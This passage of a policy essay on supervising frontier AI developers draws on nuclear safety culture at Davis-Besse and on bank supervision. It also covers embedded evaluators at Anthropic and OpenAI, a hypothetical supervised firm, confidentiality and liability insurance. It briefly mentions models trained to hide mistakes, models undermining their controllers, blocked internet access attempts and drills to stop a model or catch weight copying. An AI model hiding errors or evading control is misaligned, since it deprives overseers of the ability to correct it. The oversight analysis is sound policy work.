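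The term "safety culture" comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency's study of the 1986 Chernobyl accident. American officials were slow to inspect for it. In 1998 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) considered assessing nuclear plant managers directly, but decided to infer their competence from how well the plants ran. In 2002 a plant that seemed to run well came close to a serious accident.

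### The hole at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a hole the size of a pineapple in the lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked tube, and the acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel, down to a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick. The lining wasn't designed to hold back the reactor's high-pressure water, and it had begun to bulge. If it had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted. The NRC's preliminary estimate was that the lid could have lasted another 2 to 13 months.

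The acid had been corroding the lid for at least four years, and there were many signs of it. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors, describes how the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, had to clean boric acid out of the air coolers 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001, though they had seldom needed cleaning before. FirstEnergy made the cleaning routine and didn't find the leak. For more than a decade, mainly because of the cost, it had also put off a modification that would have made the lid easier to inspect. When the NRC asked for an inspection of the tubes by the end of 2001, FirstEnergy wanted to wait for a refueling shutdown planned for March, and they compromised on mid-February.

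An NRC task force listed ten failings at the plant (NRC 2002). Managers had treated the symptoms of problems to avoid disrupting production, accepted degraded equipment for years, and failed to ask questions about important safety work.

The NRC's inspectors knew about the leakage, the acid and the rust. The unexplained leakage had risen from about 0.06 gallons a minute to as much as 0.25, but the legal limit was 1 gallon, so nobody pursued it. A FirstEnergy official said he had shown one inspector photographs of rust-colored deposits on the lid in 2000. The inspector didn't remember them, and said he wouldn't have thought them significant at the time. The NRC considered FirstEnergy a good performer, so it inspected the plant less and concentrated on plants with worse records.

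GAO recommended that the NRC find a way to assess safety culture directly, as Canada, Finland and other countries did. The NRC objected that such judgments were subjective and would draw its staff into managing the plants. GAO replied that it wanted officials to watch for declining performance, not to dictate how a company organized itself.

The NRC examined the safety culture at Davis-Besse before letting the plant restart in March 2004. A survey in November 2003 had found that about 17 percent of workers still thought managers cared more about cost and schedule than about safety and quality. Nobody could say whether that was low enough. The NRC kept following up, and was not satisfied until 2009 that FirstEnergy had fixed its organizational problems.

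### What the NRC does with signs of a bad culture

The NRC's *Final Safety Culture Policy Statement* (2011) asks everyone the agency regulates to put safety ahead of competing goals. It lists nine traits of a good culture, including leaders whose decisions show a commitment to safety, prompt correction of problems, and freedom to raise concerns without retaliation. Another is a "questioning attitude", meaning that people keep challenging existing conditions instead of growing complacent. The statement is not enforceable, and the NRC did not write the traits for use in inspections. The agency says it will watch how companies perform but "will not monitor or trend values".

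The NRC's routine inspections have more force. Inspectors rate each problem they find from green, for very low safety significance, through white and yellow to red. They can also attribute a problem to one of three "cross-cutting areas" that may affect a whole plant: human performance, finding and fixing problems, and workers' freedom to raise concerns. If a worker did maintenance without an approved work order, for example, an inspector might attribute this to human performance.

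Under the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), 20 findings about human performance in 12 months, or 12 about identifying and fixing problems, make a "theme". A single finding about the freedom to raise concerns is enough if it affected more than one person. Officials check for themes twice a year. A theme that persists through three checks in a row, or normally four if it is about the freedom to raise concerns, becomes a "cross-cutting issue". The NRC then follows up. If the issue continues, the NRC can ask for an independent assessment of the plant's culture or meet the company's directors.

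Serious findings bring a faster response. After one yellow finding, the company must consider whether its culture contributed. After a red finding, or more than one yellow, the NRC expects outsiders to assess the culture and normally does its own assessment as well. If the NRC loses confidence that the company can run the plant safely, it orders a shutdown. It bases that order on failures that inspectors can document, although a weak culture helps explain the decision.

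This system is getting less information. According to Safford's *Staff Requirements* (2026), the commissioners approved a change in January 2026 to record only the broad area behind each finding, not the more detailed cause. They also told staff to reconsider the thresholds for themes. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* says that changes adopted or proposed since 2025 cut routine inspection hours by 38 percent, which the agency justifies partly by the industry's improved performance. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), expects fewer documented findings of very low significance. Themes depend on these findings, and the early signs at Davis-Besse also looked minor.

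### Does measured culture predict safety?

Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014) provide the best evidence in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*. In the summer of 2010 they surveyed workers at 63 American nuclear sites, 97 percent of the total. They used 2,876 responses, an average of 46 per site. Workers rated statements such as "nuclear safety takes priority over production goals" from 1 to 7, and the researchers compared each site's average with its record that year and the next.

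The table shows how closely better culture scores went with fewer problems. A correlation of −1 would mean a perfect relationship, and 0 would mean none.

| Problem | Same year | Next year |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned emergency shutdowns | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Safety complaints to the NRC | −0.21 (may be chance) | −0.36 |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27 | −0.45 |
| Events caused by human error | −0.36 | −0.22 (may be chance) |
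| Extra NRC oversight | −0.23 (may be chance) | −0.30 |
| Production lost to unplanned events | −0.11 (may be chance) | −0.31 |
| Workplace injuries | 0.01 (may be chance) | −0.25 (may be chance) |

The researchers tested the overall score against 11 measures in each of two years, and 13 of the 22 correlations were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about one, so the survey was probably detecting something real. But the relationships were modest. The correlation between culture scores and emergency shutdowns was −0.37, which means the scores accounted for about 14 percent (0.37 squared) of the variation in shutdowns.

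The study can't show that a bad culture caused the problems. Workers may rate a plant's culture lower because it has just had a bad year. The next year's results don't rule this out, because a troubled plant often stays troubled and the researchers did not adjust for that. The study did not measure major accidents, because they are so rare. Morrow and colleagues also warn that nobody has established what score would count as healthy.

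In the study, workers at almost every plant agreed that raising safety concerns was their own responsibility, and their answers had little to do with how the plant performed. Performance was much more closely related to answers about whether colleagues actually questioned things and reported problems. A survey asking AI researchers whether they care about safety would therefore reveal very little. Examiners should ask what happened the last time somebody objected.

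Some surveys miss even differences that ought to be obvious. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Surveys of organizational culture and safety culture in nuclear power* reported that, at one plant, a scale designed to measure safety culture failed to distinguish between groups that should have differed.

### Psychologists in Dutch boardrooms

The Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank, relies less on surveys. After the 2008 financial crisis it hired organizational psychologists to examine how the leaders of banks and insurers make decisions. The psychologists read board minutes, send out questionnaires, interview directors individually and sit in on meetings. They then look for patterns that appear in more than one source.

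Suppose a bank's chief executive tells the psychologists that directors are free to disagree, but the minutes show that the board hasn't rejected a proposal in two years, and at the meeting the others stop arguing as soon as the chief executive has spoken. Supervisors would describe this pattern to the board, ask it to change, and check later whether it had. They could do this before the bank had lost any money. The NRC, by contrast, identifies a theme in human performance, or in how a plant fixes its problems, only after inspectors have recorded at least a dozen findings.

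Directors may behave better while a psychologist is watching, though it is hard for a whole board to keep up a pretence that its minutes contradict. A more serious weakness is that most public accounts of the method come from the central bank, and they explain how it works but offer little evidence that it made the banks safer.

### Can a company fake a good culture?

Managers would have a strong reason to coach their staff if a license depended on a survey. In the American study, the researchers asked senior managers to announce the survey and encourage people to take part, which did little harm when the results carried no penalty. Carroll's *Safety Culture as an Ongoing Process* describes a more promising use, in which a department at a nuclear plant with an apparent culture problem treated its survey as a starting point for examining itself. A regulator could likewise use poor scores to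 choose whom to interview, then check what those people said against the company's records.

Another objection is that culture is too vague to regulate. The NRC responds by looking at conduct. When it does its own assessment of a plant's culture, it instructs its staff to examine whether policies, programs and processes ensure that safety problems get the attention they need. A finding about these is easier to defend in court than an opinion about values, but this approach can lead inspectors back to paperwork. FirstEnergy, for example, had a program for controlling boric acid corrosion that didn't work.

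Talk of culture can also shift blame from executives to staff, since a company can say after an accident that its workers were complacent. One of the NRC's nine traits is personal accountability, which could encourage this. But the policy also covers leaders' decisions. At Davis-Besse, the task force criticized managers, and FirstEnergy replaced the plant's management.

Other critics think the NRC does too little. In *NRC and Safety Culture*, Lochbaum (2014) mocks the agency for calling good cultures important without requiring companies to have them. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* (2017) credits the NRC with repeatedly restoring good cultures at plants, but reports that too many NRC employees feared reprisals. Such fear would also matter at an AI regulator, because an examiner who is afraid to contradict a superior is unlikely to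 report that a powerful company's staff are afraid too.

### What examiners could look for at an AI developer

OpenAI's engineers noticed the network traffic in May 2026 but didn't understand it until July, which was a smaller version of the Davis-Besse problem. Examiners could look for the habits that let such warnings pass, using evidence that would be hard to stage.

| Sign | What to check | What could mislead examiners |
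|---|---|---|
| Who can delay a release | Who has actually done it in the past year, and what happened to them | A careful company may rarely need a delay |
| How managers answer dissent | Whether each written objection got a reasoned reply before the decision | Staff may have stopped objecting |
| Deadlines against tests | Whether the release date moved or the tests shrank when testing ran late | Some tests turn out to be unnecessary |
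| Departures of safety staff | Exit interviews, and whether anyone fixed the problems they described | People also leave for money or a new job |

The third sign is probably the most useful because it shows how a company chose between safety and speed. Suppose testing ran late before six of a company's last ten releases. If the company postponed five of the six, its managers were evidently willing to accept delays for safety. If it cut the tests short five times, examiners should ask why in each case, regardless of the commitments in its safety framework.

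Departures from safety teams are hard to interpret because the teams are small. If 10 percent of AI researchers leave their jobs in a normal year, a team of 80 would lose eight people on average, but it would lose 12 or more about one year in ten by chance. A regulator watching five such teams would see at least one of them lose that many in about 40 percent of years. A high number of departures can prompt an interview, but it doesn't prove that anything is wrong.

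### The resignations of autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him as writing, "Neither company is acting responsibly." Coxon said the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they faced, though he didn't call it fake. He also said that researchers who saw the dangers carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

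Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied in a personal capacity that Coxon was right about the danger. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. He thought Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken". According to the outlet Digital Market Reports, OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

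These resignations are evidence, but people who resign in protest aren't a random sample of the staff. Those who stay may have valuable shares and reasons to keep quiet. The NRC sensibly treats similar complaints from plant workers as unproven allegations and looks into them.

Robinson's complaint would be easier to investigate. Examiners could compare drafts of OpenAI's safety reports with the published versions and the original test results, and ask who made each change. If managers had removed inconvenient findings, the drafts would probably show it. OpenAI would deserve to have it on record if the changes were ordinary editing.

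Coxon's complaint is mostly about competition, which examiners at one company can't fix. The exchange is also some evidence in Anthropic's favor, since a senior employee felt free to agree publicly with a departing critic. But frank discussion is only part of a good culture. The Davis-Besse plant kept running after people reported the acid and the rust.

### Where reactors are a poor guide

A regulator couldn't expect a clear answer from repeating the nuclear survey on AI developers. Even with ten companies, a correlation would need to be stronger than about 0.63 to pass the usual test of statistical significance, and none of the correlations between culture and safety in the nuclear study came close. AI developers have also had few serious accidents from which to learn which habits matter. Examiners could compare teams within a company, or track minor events such as blocked attempts by a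 model to reach the internet. But a rise in these events could mean either that the models had become more dangerous or that the monitoring had improved.

Nuclear engineers also largely agree on what the cautious choice is. When they doubt that a reactor is safe, they can shut it down and keep it cool. AI researchers have no such agreement. Some think a developer should stop training when it can't show that its next model is safe, while others think that if one developer stopped by itself, a more reckless one would take the lead. An examiner who marked a company down for either view would be enforcing a position on AI strategy. It would be fairer to check whether the company follows the rules it has accepted, and whether its staff can challenge them.

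Any assessment goes out of date when a company grows rapidly. If a company doubles from 2,000 employees to 4,000 in a year, at least half of them have been there for less than a year. The NRC needs three reviews over a year to turn a theme into a cross-cutting issue, and a developer might replace its leading model several times in that period. AI examiners would have to repeat their checks every few months, and again after a merger, a change of chief executive or the loss of a whole safety team.

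## What would supervisors examine inside an AI developer, and who would see their findings?

AI examiners who repeated their checks every few months would soon have more records than they could read, so they would need a way to choose what to examine. Bank supervisors have developed one over decades. Since September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have begun letting outside evaluators work inside their companies, which gives some idea of how the bank supervisors' method might work for AI developers.

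### How examiners work at a large bank

In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people working exclusively on each of the eight largest American bank holding companies. *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions*, by Eisenbach and fellow economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, describes what these teams did. The teams spent most of their time reading the banks' daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports. Many were reports that the banks' own managers used, so they were harder to embellish than a form designed for the government.

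If a trading desk exceeds its risk limit several times in a month, a bank examiner can request the documents behind the reported breaches and meet the desk's manager to ask how they became comfortable with the risk. Examiners often learn more this way than from reading the bank's policy on limits.

A more serious concern can lead to a targeted review, in which several examiners spend weeks on one subject. They request files in advance, test a sample of transactions and interview staff. Examiners mainly judge whether the bank manages its risks competently and leave the choice of risks to its managers. Examiners work through the raw data themselves when a question is especially important or the bank's explanation looks incomplete.

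In a horizontal review, examiners put the same questions to several banks at once. This can reveal weaknesses that examiners might miss by looking at one bank alone, such as checking computer backups once a year when competitors check every month. The best-known horizontal review is the annual stress test, in which the Fed estimates whether each large bank would have enough capital to survive a severe recession.

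When examiners find a weakness, they describe it in a letter to the bank as a "matter requiring attention" and set a deadline. The bank replies with a plan to fix the weakness, and examiners check the fix before they close the matter. Their findings over the year also count toward the bank's rating.

Nuclear regulators rely more on having inspectors on site. The NRC has traditionally kept at least two resident inspectors at each plant. They have offices there, can walk into the control room unannounced, and choose much of what they watch. Specialists visit to inspect subjects such as security. Resident inspectors can still fail to understand what they see, as happened with the rust at Davis-Besse.

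An AI examiner would have less need to work on site, because most of the evidence is digital. British bank supervisors generally work from their own offices. The main reason to examine an AI developer on its premises is security, since examiners who use the company's computers don't have to take away copies of its secrets.

### Adapting bank supervision to AI

Wills would have AI supervisors start by learning how developers work and spreading good safety practices among companies, then use their stronger powers later if they found serious risks. Supervisors could also slow a release to give critical institutions time to prepare. The government could begin supervision without writing detailed rules for risks nobody yet understands, but companies might not always know how to comply.

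Examiners could start by asking for the evidence that the company's own safety team relies on. For a frontier developer, this would include logs of what models did, the reasoning models write out before acting, and versions of a model without safeguards, which show what someone who stole the model could do with it. Examiners might also need the training data if they suspected someone had tampered with it.

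Examiners would probably need to see a developer's training methods in more than the rare cases some supporters of supervision expect. If a company rewards a model in training for hiding its mistakes, the clearest evidence may be in how it set the rewards.

The most ambitious recent proposal, by Facebook co-founder Chris Hughes, would put government examiners in each laboratory from the earliest stages of model design. He made it in a Financial Times article republished in Arabic (Hughes, 2026, *شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي بحاجة إلى «رقابة لصيقة»*). A new AI supervision office would employ the examiners and reassign the lead examiner at each company after three years. Hughes thinks the FRONTIER Act falls short because under it developers would hire their own assessors, much as banks paid the agencies that rated their securities before the 2008 crisis.

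Hughes also wants stress tests for AI. An examiner might present a scenario in which a model had taken control of part of the electricity grid, and the company's staff, who would not have seen the scenario beforehand, would have to show that they could override the model or shut it down. The Fed publishes its own scenarios before each bank stress test, although Hughes says it keeps them secret. Banks gain little from seeing them early because the test uses their loans and investments as they stood on an earlier date. The Fed traditionally withheld much of the detail of how it calculates losses, but in October 2025 it proposed publishing that too. Surprise matters more in an AI drill because it tests how people react on the day.

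### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

Amodei cited bank supervision in September 2026 when he committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trained them.

The first partner was Accenture, a consulting firm. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's AI business will attack Anthropic's models to find their flaws and test their safeguards, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic is paying for the work, though it says pooled or government money would be better. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Having so much other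 business at stake gives Accenture a reason to avoid offending Anthropic.

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, is more financially independent. Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access, and was also working with SecureBio and talking to Hugging Face (Anthropic, 2026, *An update on independent evaluators*). Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). It can't veto their conclusions (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*), but it can make them remove confidential information.

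In their first big assessment, METR staff examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. From August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people studied internal data and held about 15 interviews (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

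This was a much closer look than outsiders usually get. For a review of Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 model published on September 1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access to the model, scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and one interview. Anthropic could edit the text.

METR's November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows why publication rights matter. According to the report, Anthropic let METR freely share its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

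Readers still learned something they would not have learned from Anthropic. In its public risk report in August, the company said AI was not yet speeding up its research "by a factor of 2." In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR thought it would have been more informative to call the figure roughly two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

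Before any of this came out, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to AI companies' employees, and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. METR acknowledges the ties, but it contradicted Anthropic in November, which is some evidence that the ties didn't decide the outcome. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because METR can publish an unwelcome finding but can't order Anthropic to act on it.

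### OpenAI's narrower program

Altman promised employee-like access in September as well. On November 16, OpenAI named four organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). The terms give them less access than Altman promised. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

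Six people from Apollo will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine the people and systems controlling them (Apollo Research, 2026, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*). METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for bad behavior that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*) considers Goodfire's role close to ordinary contract work. OpenAI has also let METR test its internal monitoring, and the two plan another test.

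Critics object most to the limits on talking with staff. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that nobody has set standards for embedded evaluation yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

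The rule about employees is a serious weakness, because someone who thinks their manager is hiding a problem is unlikely to report it to an outsider who must tell the company first. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo can still disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

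Under Transluce's terms, OpenAI can request redactions to what the public sees, and Transluce can't publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally. But the complete report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit parent, which is a better idea because the committee can halt a release.

| Arrangement | Time and staff | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
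| METR's review of Mythos 5.1 | Ten business days of model access | The model, test scores, a questionnaire and an interview | Anthropic could edit the text |
| METR's assessment inside Anthropic | Eleven weeks, about 2.5 full-time staff | Internal data, a private risk report, about 15 interviews | Anthropic can redact, but METR can say so |
| Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI | Four months, six people | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | Redactions, and OpenAI's confirmation of some facts |
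| Transluce's pilot at OpenAI | Six weeks | A handful of models, selected tests and safety documents | Redactions, and nothing on internal-only models |
| Fed team at a large bank in 2014 | Permanent, 15 to 20 people | Almost any record, meeting or employee | The law keeps most findings secret |

*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four levels of assurance for such arrangements, from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous verification that would work even if the company were trying to deceive the auditor. Embedded evaluators look much deeper than most earlier audits did. But a company that chooses which employees they meet could still deceive them, so these programs fall far short of the top level.

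Other developers have taken smaller steps. Google and Meta joined Anthropic and OpenAI in an early 2026 pilot in which all four let outsiders examine their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning (METR, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*). The pilot was the closest equivalent yet to a bank supervisor's horizontal review. The outside auditors promised under the White House Accord may get much less access than an employee would have.

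### One year at a supervised developer

Suppose a licensed developer called Calder has 3,000 employees and releases four models a year, and a public supervisor assigns a team to it. The table shows the team's estimated workload.

| Work | What examiners read, do and attend | Person-weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous monitoring | Alert logs, plans for large training runs, lists of who can copy the weights, weekly calls with safety and security staff | 176 |
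| Six targeted reviews | Files and about 15 interviews on one subject, such as internal deployment or staff vetting | 168 |
| Four model releases | The safety case, all test results, written objections, a meeting with the person who signs off | 48 |
| Two surprise drills | Stopping a running model, and detecting an attempt to copy weights | 30 |
| Comparison across firms | The same questions at every licensed developer | 44 |
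| Checking corrections | Tests of whether earlier repairs work | 88 |
| Rating and annual letter | The year's evidence, and meetings with the chief executive and the board's safety committee | 40 |

The total is 594 person-weeks. If each examiner works 44 weeks a year, Calder needs 13.5 examiners, slightly fewer than the Fed's teams had in 2014. The estimate assumes that four people work only on monitoring and that a targeted review takes as much work as METR's assessment of Anthropic, about 28 person-weeks.

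In January, Calder sends the team its plans for training runs and a list of known safety problems. The examiners review internal deployment first, because staff have just begun using a new model to write the company's code. Calder's monitoring system raised 40,000 alerts about its models' behavior last year. The examiners draw 200 at random and check what staff did about each one.

If staff had mishandled 2 percent of all alerts, a sample of 200 would have a 98 percent chance of including at least one of them. Sampling therefore works well for finding sloppy habits, but it would have only a 0.5 percent chance of picking up a single serious alert that a manager had hidden. For this reason, the examiners also read every alert that the system marked as severe and interview engineers who have recently left.

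They find that nobody looked at 11 of the 200 alerts until days later, and that all 11 came in at night. The review doesn't show that any model did harm. The team writes to the board anyway, gives Calder 30 days to arrange night cover, and asks the examiners at the other developers whether those companies have the same gap.

In June the team runs a drill at three in the morning. An engineer answers the alert within four minutes but then spends 50 minutes looking for someone with authority to stop the run. Calder's repair put an engineer on duty at night but didn't give them that authority. The examiners reopen the matter and tell Calder not to begin its next large training run until the night engineer can stop a run alone.

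By September, Calder is ready to release a model. The examiners have followed the training, so they already know which tests gave worrying results and can concentrate on what the company did about them. In December they meet the board's safety committee without managers present, explain the company's rating, and learn whether the directors knew about the problem in June.

Six companies like Calder would need about 81 examiners. At $400,000 each, including support, they would cost roughly $32 million a year, which the companies could easily cover through license fees. Recruiting them would be harder, because developers can pay more. Wills suggests governments can still attract some by offering them authority over important decisions.

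Examiners could use AI for part of the reading. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, which METR mostly used to analyze data. But Calder's examiners should not rely on Calder's model to search for evidence of its own misbehavior. They could use one or two models from other developers and check a sample of the results by hand.

### Why bank supervisors keep secrets

The public would see almost nothing of such a year of bank supervision. American law treats the examiners' letters, the bank's rating and much of what the bank gives examiners as confidential supervisory information, which neither the bank nor its supervisor may normally disclose. Courts also recognize a privilege for supervisors' opinions and recommendations, although a judge can override it. Formal enforcement orders are generally public.

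Companies are more candid with examiners when their answers stay confidential. If Calder's head of security admits that contractors can copy the weights, the company doesn't want the admission to appear in a newspaper, a competitor's sales pitch or a lawsuit. Without some confidentiality, lawyers would check every answer and examiners would hear about problems later. Employees who criticize their managers also need protection.

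Bank ratings are also kept confidential because depositors who learn of a poor rating may withdraw their money and cause the failure that examiners were trying to prevent. This reason hardly applies to AI developers, which have no depositors. Customers might leave after a bad rating, and lenders might hesitate, but neither could usually destroy the company in a weekend. The case for hiding an AI developer's overall rating is therefore weaker.

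Confidentiality rules also protect supervisors from embarrassment. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks, and the public learned this only because the Fed chose to release the records afterward. Confidentiality can also be unfair to a company. A bank that thinks its examiner is unreasonable can appeal within the agency, but it can't publish the examiner's letter.

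In banking, the government decides most of what stays secret, while at Anthropic and OpenAI the company being examined can insist on redactions. A licensing law should let the supervisor decide what to redact and give the developer a chance to object. Otherwise a company could call an embarrassing fact a trade secret, and outsiders would have no way to check.

### What AI supervisors could publish

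The NRC is more open than bank regulators. It publishes ordinary inspection reports and each plant's overall standing, so people living near a reactor can follow its record. For security inspections, it reveals little more than whether inspectors found problems, because the details could help an attacker.

An AI supervisor could divide individual findings in the same way. Suppose examiners discover that one engineer at Calder can copy a model's weights without anybody else's approval. The supervisor could immediately announce that Calder has one serious open security finding and give the deadline for fixing it. After Calder fixed it, the supervisor could describe the weakness. It would never publish instructions for exploiting the weakness that might work at another company.

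The supervisor could also publish every developer's rating each year, with the number of findings still unresolved after their deadlines. The public could then see whether companies were causing new problems and whether officials were tolerating existing ones. Training methods, employees' names and the results of tests for weapons knowledge would stay secret.

Supervisors could copy METR's table for evidence that has to stay secret, listing what they had withheld and how much their conclusions depended on it. Redactions don't always deprive the public of much. In the pilot with four developers early in 2026, METR reported that, except where it said otherwise, the companies had withheld nothing else important to its conclusions. But the November assessment covered the speed of research, which competitors want to know. A congressional committee with security clearance could read the full version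 on subjects like that.

More openness would probably make some conversations with examiners less frank. To limit this, the law could require supervisors to publish their findings but keep the interviews behind them confidential, and to treat problems a company reports itself more leniently than problems it hides.

### Stealing secrets through the supervisor

A supervisor would hold information about every frontier developer's weaknesses, which could make it a better target for attackers than any one company. In 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank supervisor, disclosed that attackers had broken into its email system and read about 100 officials' messages for more than a year, including sensitive information about the condition of banks. JPMorgan Chase and BNY then reportedly restricted what they sent the agency electronically, which reduced its access to their information.

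Attackers have also targeted AI evaluators. METR (2026) reports that in March 2026 thieves stole one of its digital keys and used it to run up charges on public models. In May, others systematically probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes neither group obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

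The best protection is for the supervisor to hold as little sensitive material as possible. Examiners can run tests on the developer's premises and leave the weights and training code there, as Transluce's team will do by using OpenAI's devices. Their notes are harder to leave behind, because a team comparing six companies needs to combine its findings. A thief could use those notes to identify the developer with the weakest security, so the supervisor should protect them at least as well as the developers must protect their weights.

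## How much capital or insurance should a licensed developer carry?

A thief who stole a model from a badly secured developer could do more harm than the developer could pay for. A financial responsibility requirement makes a firm hold capital, insurance or another guarantee against the harm it may cause. Lawmakers might want one so that victims get paid, so that the developer has a financial reason to be careful, or so that an insurer with its own money at risk inspects the developer. The right amount depends heavily on which of these they want. A $2 billion policy might be enough to make an insurer send engineers to inspect the developer, but it would cover very little of the harm from a pandemic.

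### Bank capital protects against a different kind of loss

A bank's capital absorbs losses on the bank's own assets. Supervisors can set a bank's capital requirement by studying its loans, because the bank can't lose more on them than it lent.

The worst harm a developer could cause would fall on outsiders, and the size of that harm has little to do with the developer's assets. If a model helped someone start an epidemic, the damage would be the same whether the developer owned $10 billion of data centers or $100 billion. A capital ratio based on the developer's assets would therefore be a poor measure of the damage the capital might have to cover.

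Much of a developer's wealth might also disappear after an AI disaster, just when victims needed it, because chips, data centers and shares in other AI companies could all lose value. For victims to be able to collect, a regulator would have to require safer assets, such as government bonds. Ordinary capital can still get a company through a bad year without cuts to its security staff. Money for closing down a failed developer is a separate requirement.

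### The judgment-proof problem

In 1986 the economist Steven Shavell analyzed what happens when a company can't pay for all the harm it might cause. Such a company is "judgment-proof" for the part it can't pay, because bankruptcy ends the victims' claims. It therefore has too little reason to prevent the harm. Its expected payment is

p × min(L, A + I)

where p is the chance of a disaster in a given year, L is the loss, A is the company's assets and I is its insurance. The insurer pays part of the bill, but an insurer that judges the risk correctly will recover its expected share through the premium.

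Suppose a developer with $100 billion of assets and no insurance has a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. The company can lose only its $100 billion, so its expected payment is $100 million a year, a tenth of the expected harm.

A precaution that halved the chance of disaster would prevent $500 million of expected harm a year but save the company only $50 million. If the precaution cost $200 million a year, the company would lose money by taking it, even though society would benefit overall.

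Closing the gap with insurance would take a $900 billion policy. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, estimates that any one company can buy at most about $20 billion of coverage commercially. All American property and casualty insurers together have a financial cushion of only about $1.1 trillion. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which insures AI but did not fund the research.

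The formula also assumes that the victims win in court. They may have to prove that the developer was negligent, or that its model caused the harm. If they had a 50% chance of winning, the developer's expected payment would fall to $50 million.

Insurance can make a company less careful, a problem economists call moral hazard. If an insurer covered a $10 billion loss in full for a fixed premium, the company would save nothing by preventing that loss. Insurers try to avoid this by making customers pay the first part of any loss, charging riskier customers more, and refusing to cover those who don't take certain precautions. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who studies AI liability, would go further and have insurance pay only after the developer's own assets had run out.

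Trout at first thought judgment-proofness was the main problem but came to doubt it. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each have net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars and could survive a $20 billion bill. Several startups probably could not have in 2025, though Trout thought Anthropic and OpenAI might raise the money from investors. Both are much larger now, but a high share price is a poor guide to what victims could collect, because investors might sell as soon as they heard about the disaster.

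Trout also guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. The example above supports this, since another $80 billion at stake would raise the expected payment by $80 million a year, while by one estimate OpenAI spent more than $5 billion on research and development in 2024. Trout thinks three other problems are at least as important: the race for market share, overconfidence, and safety research benefiting competitors as much as the company paying for it. An insurer could reduce these problems only by changing what the company does.

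### How nuclear operators share the bill

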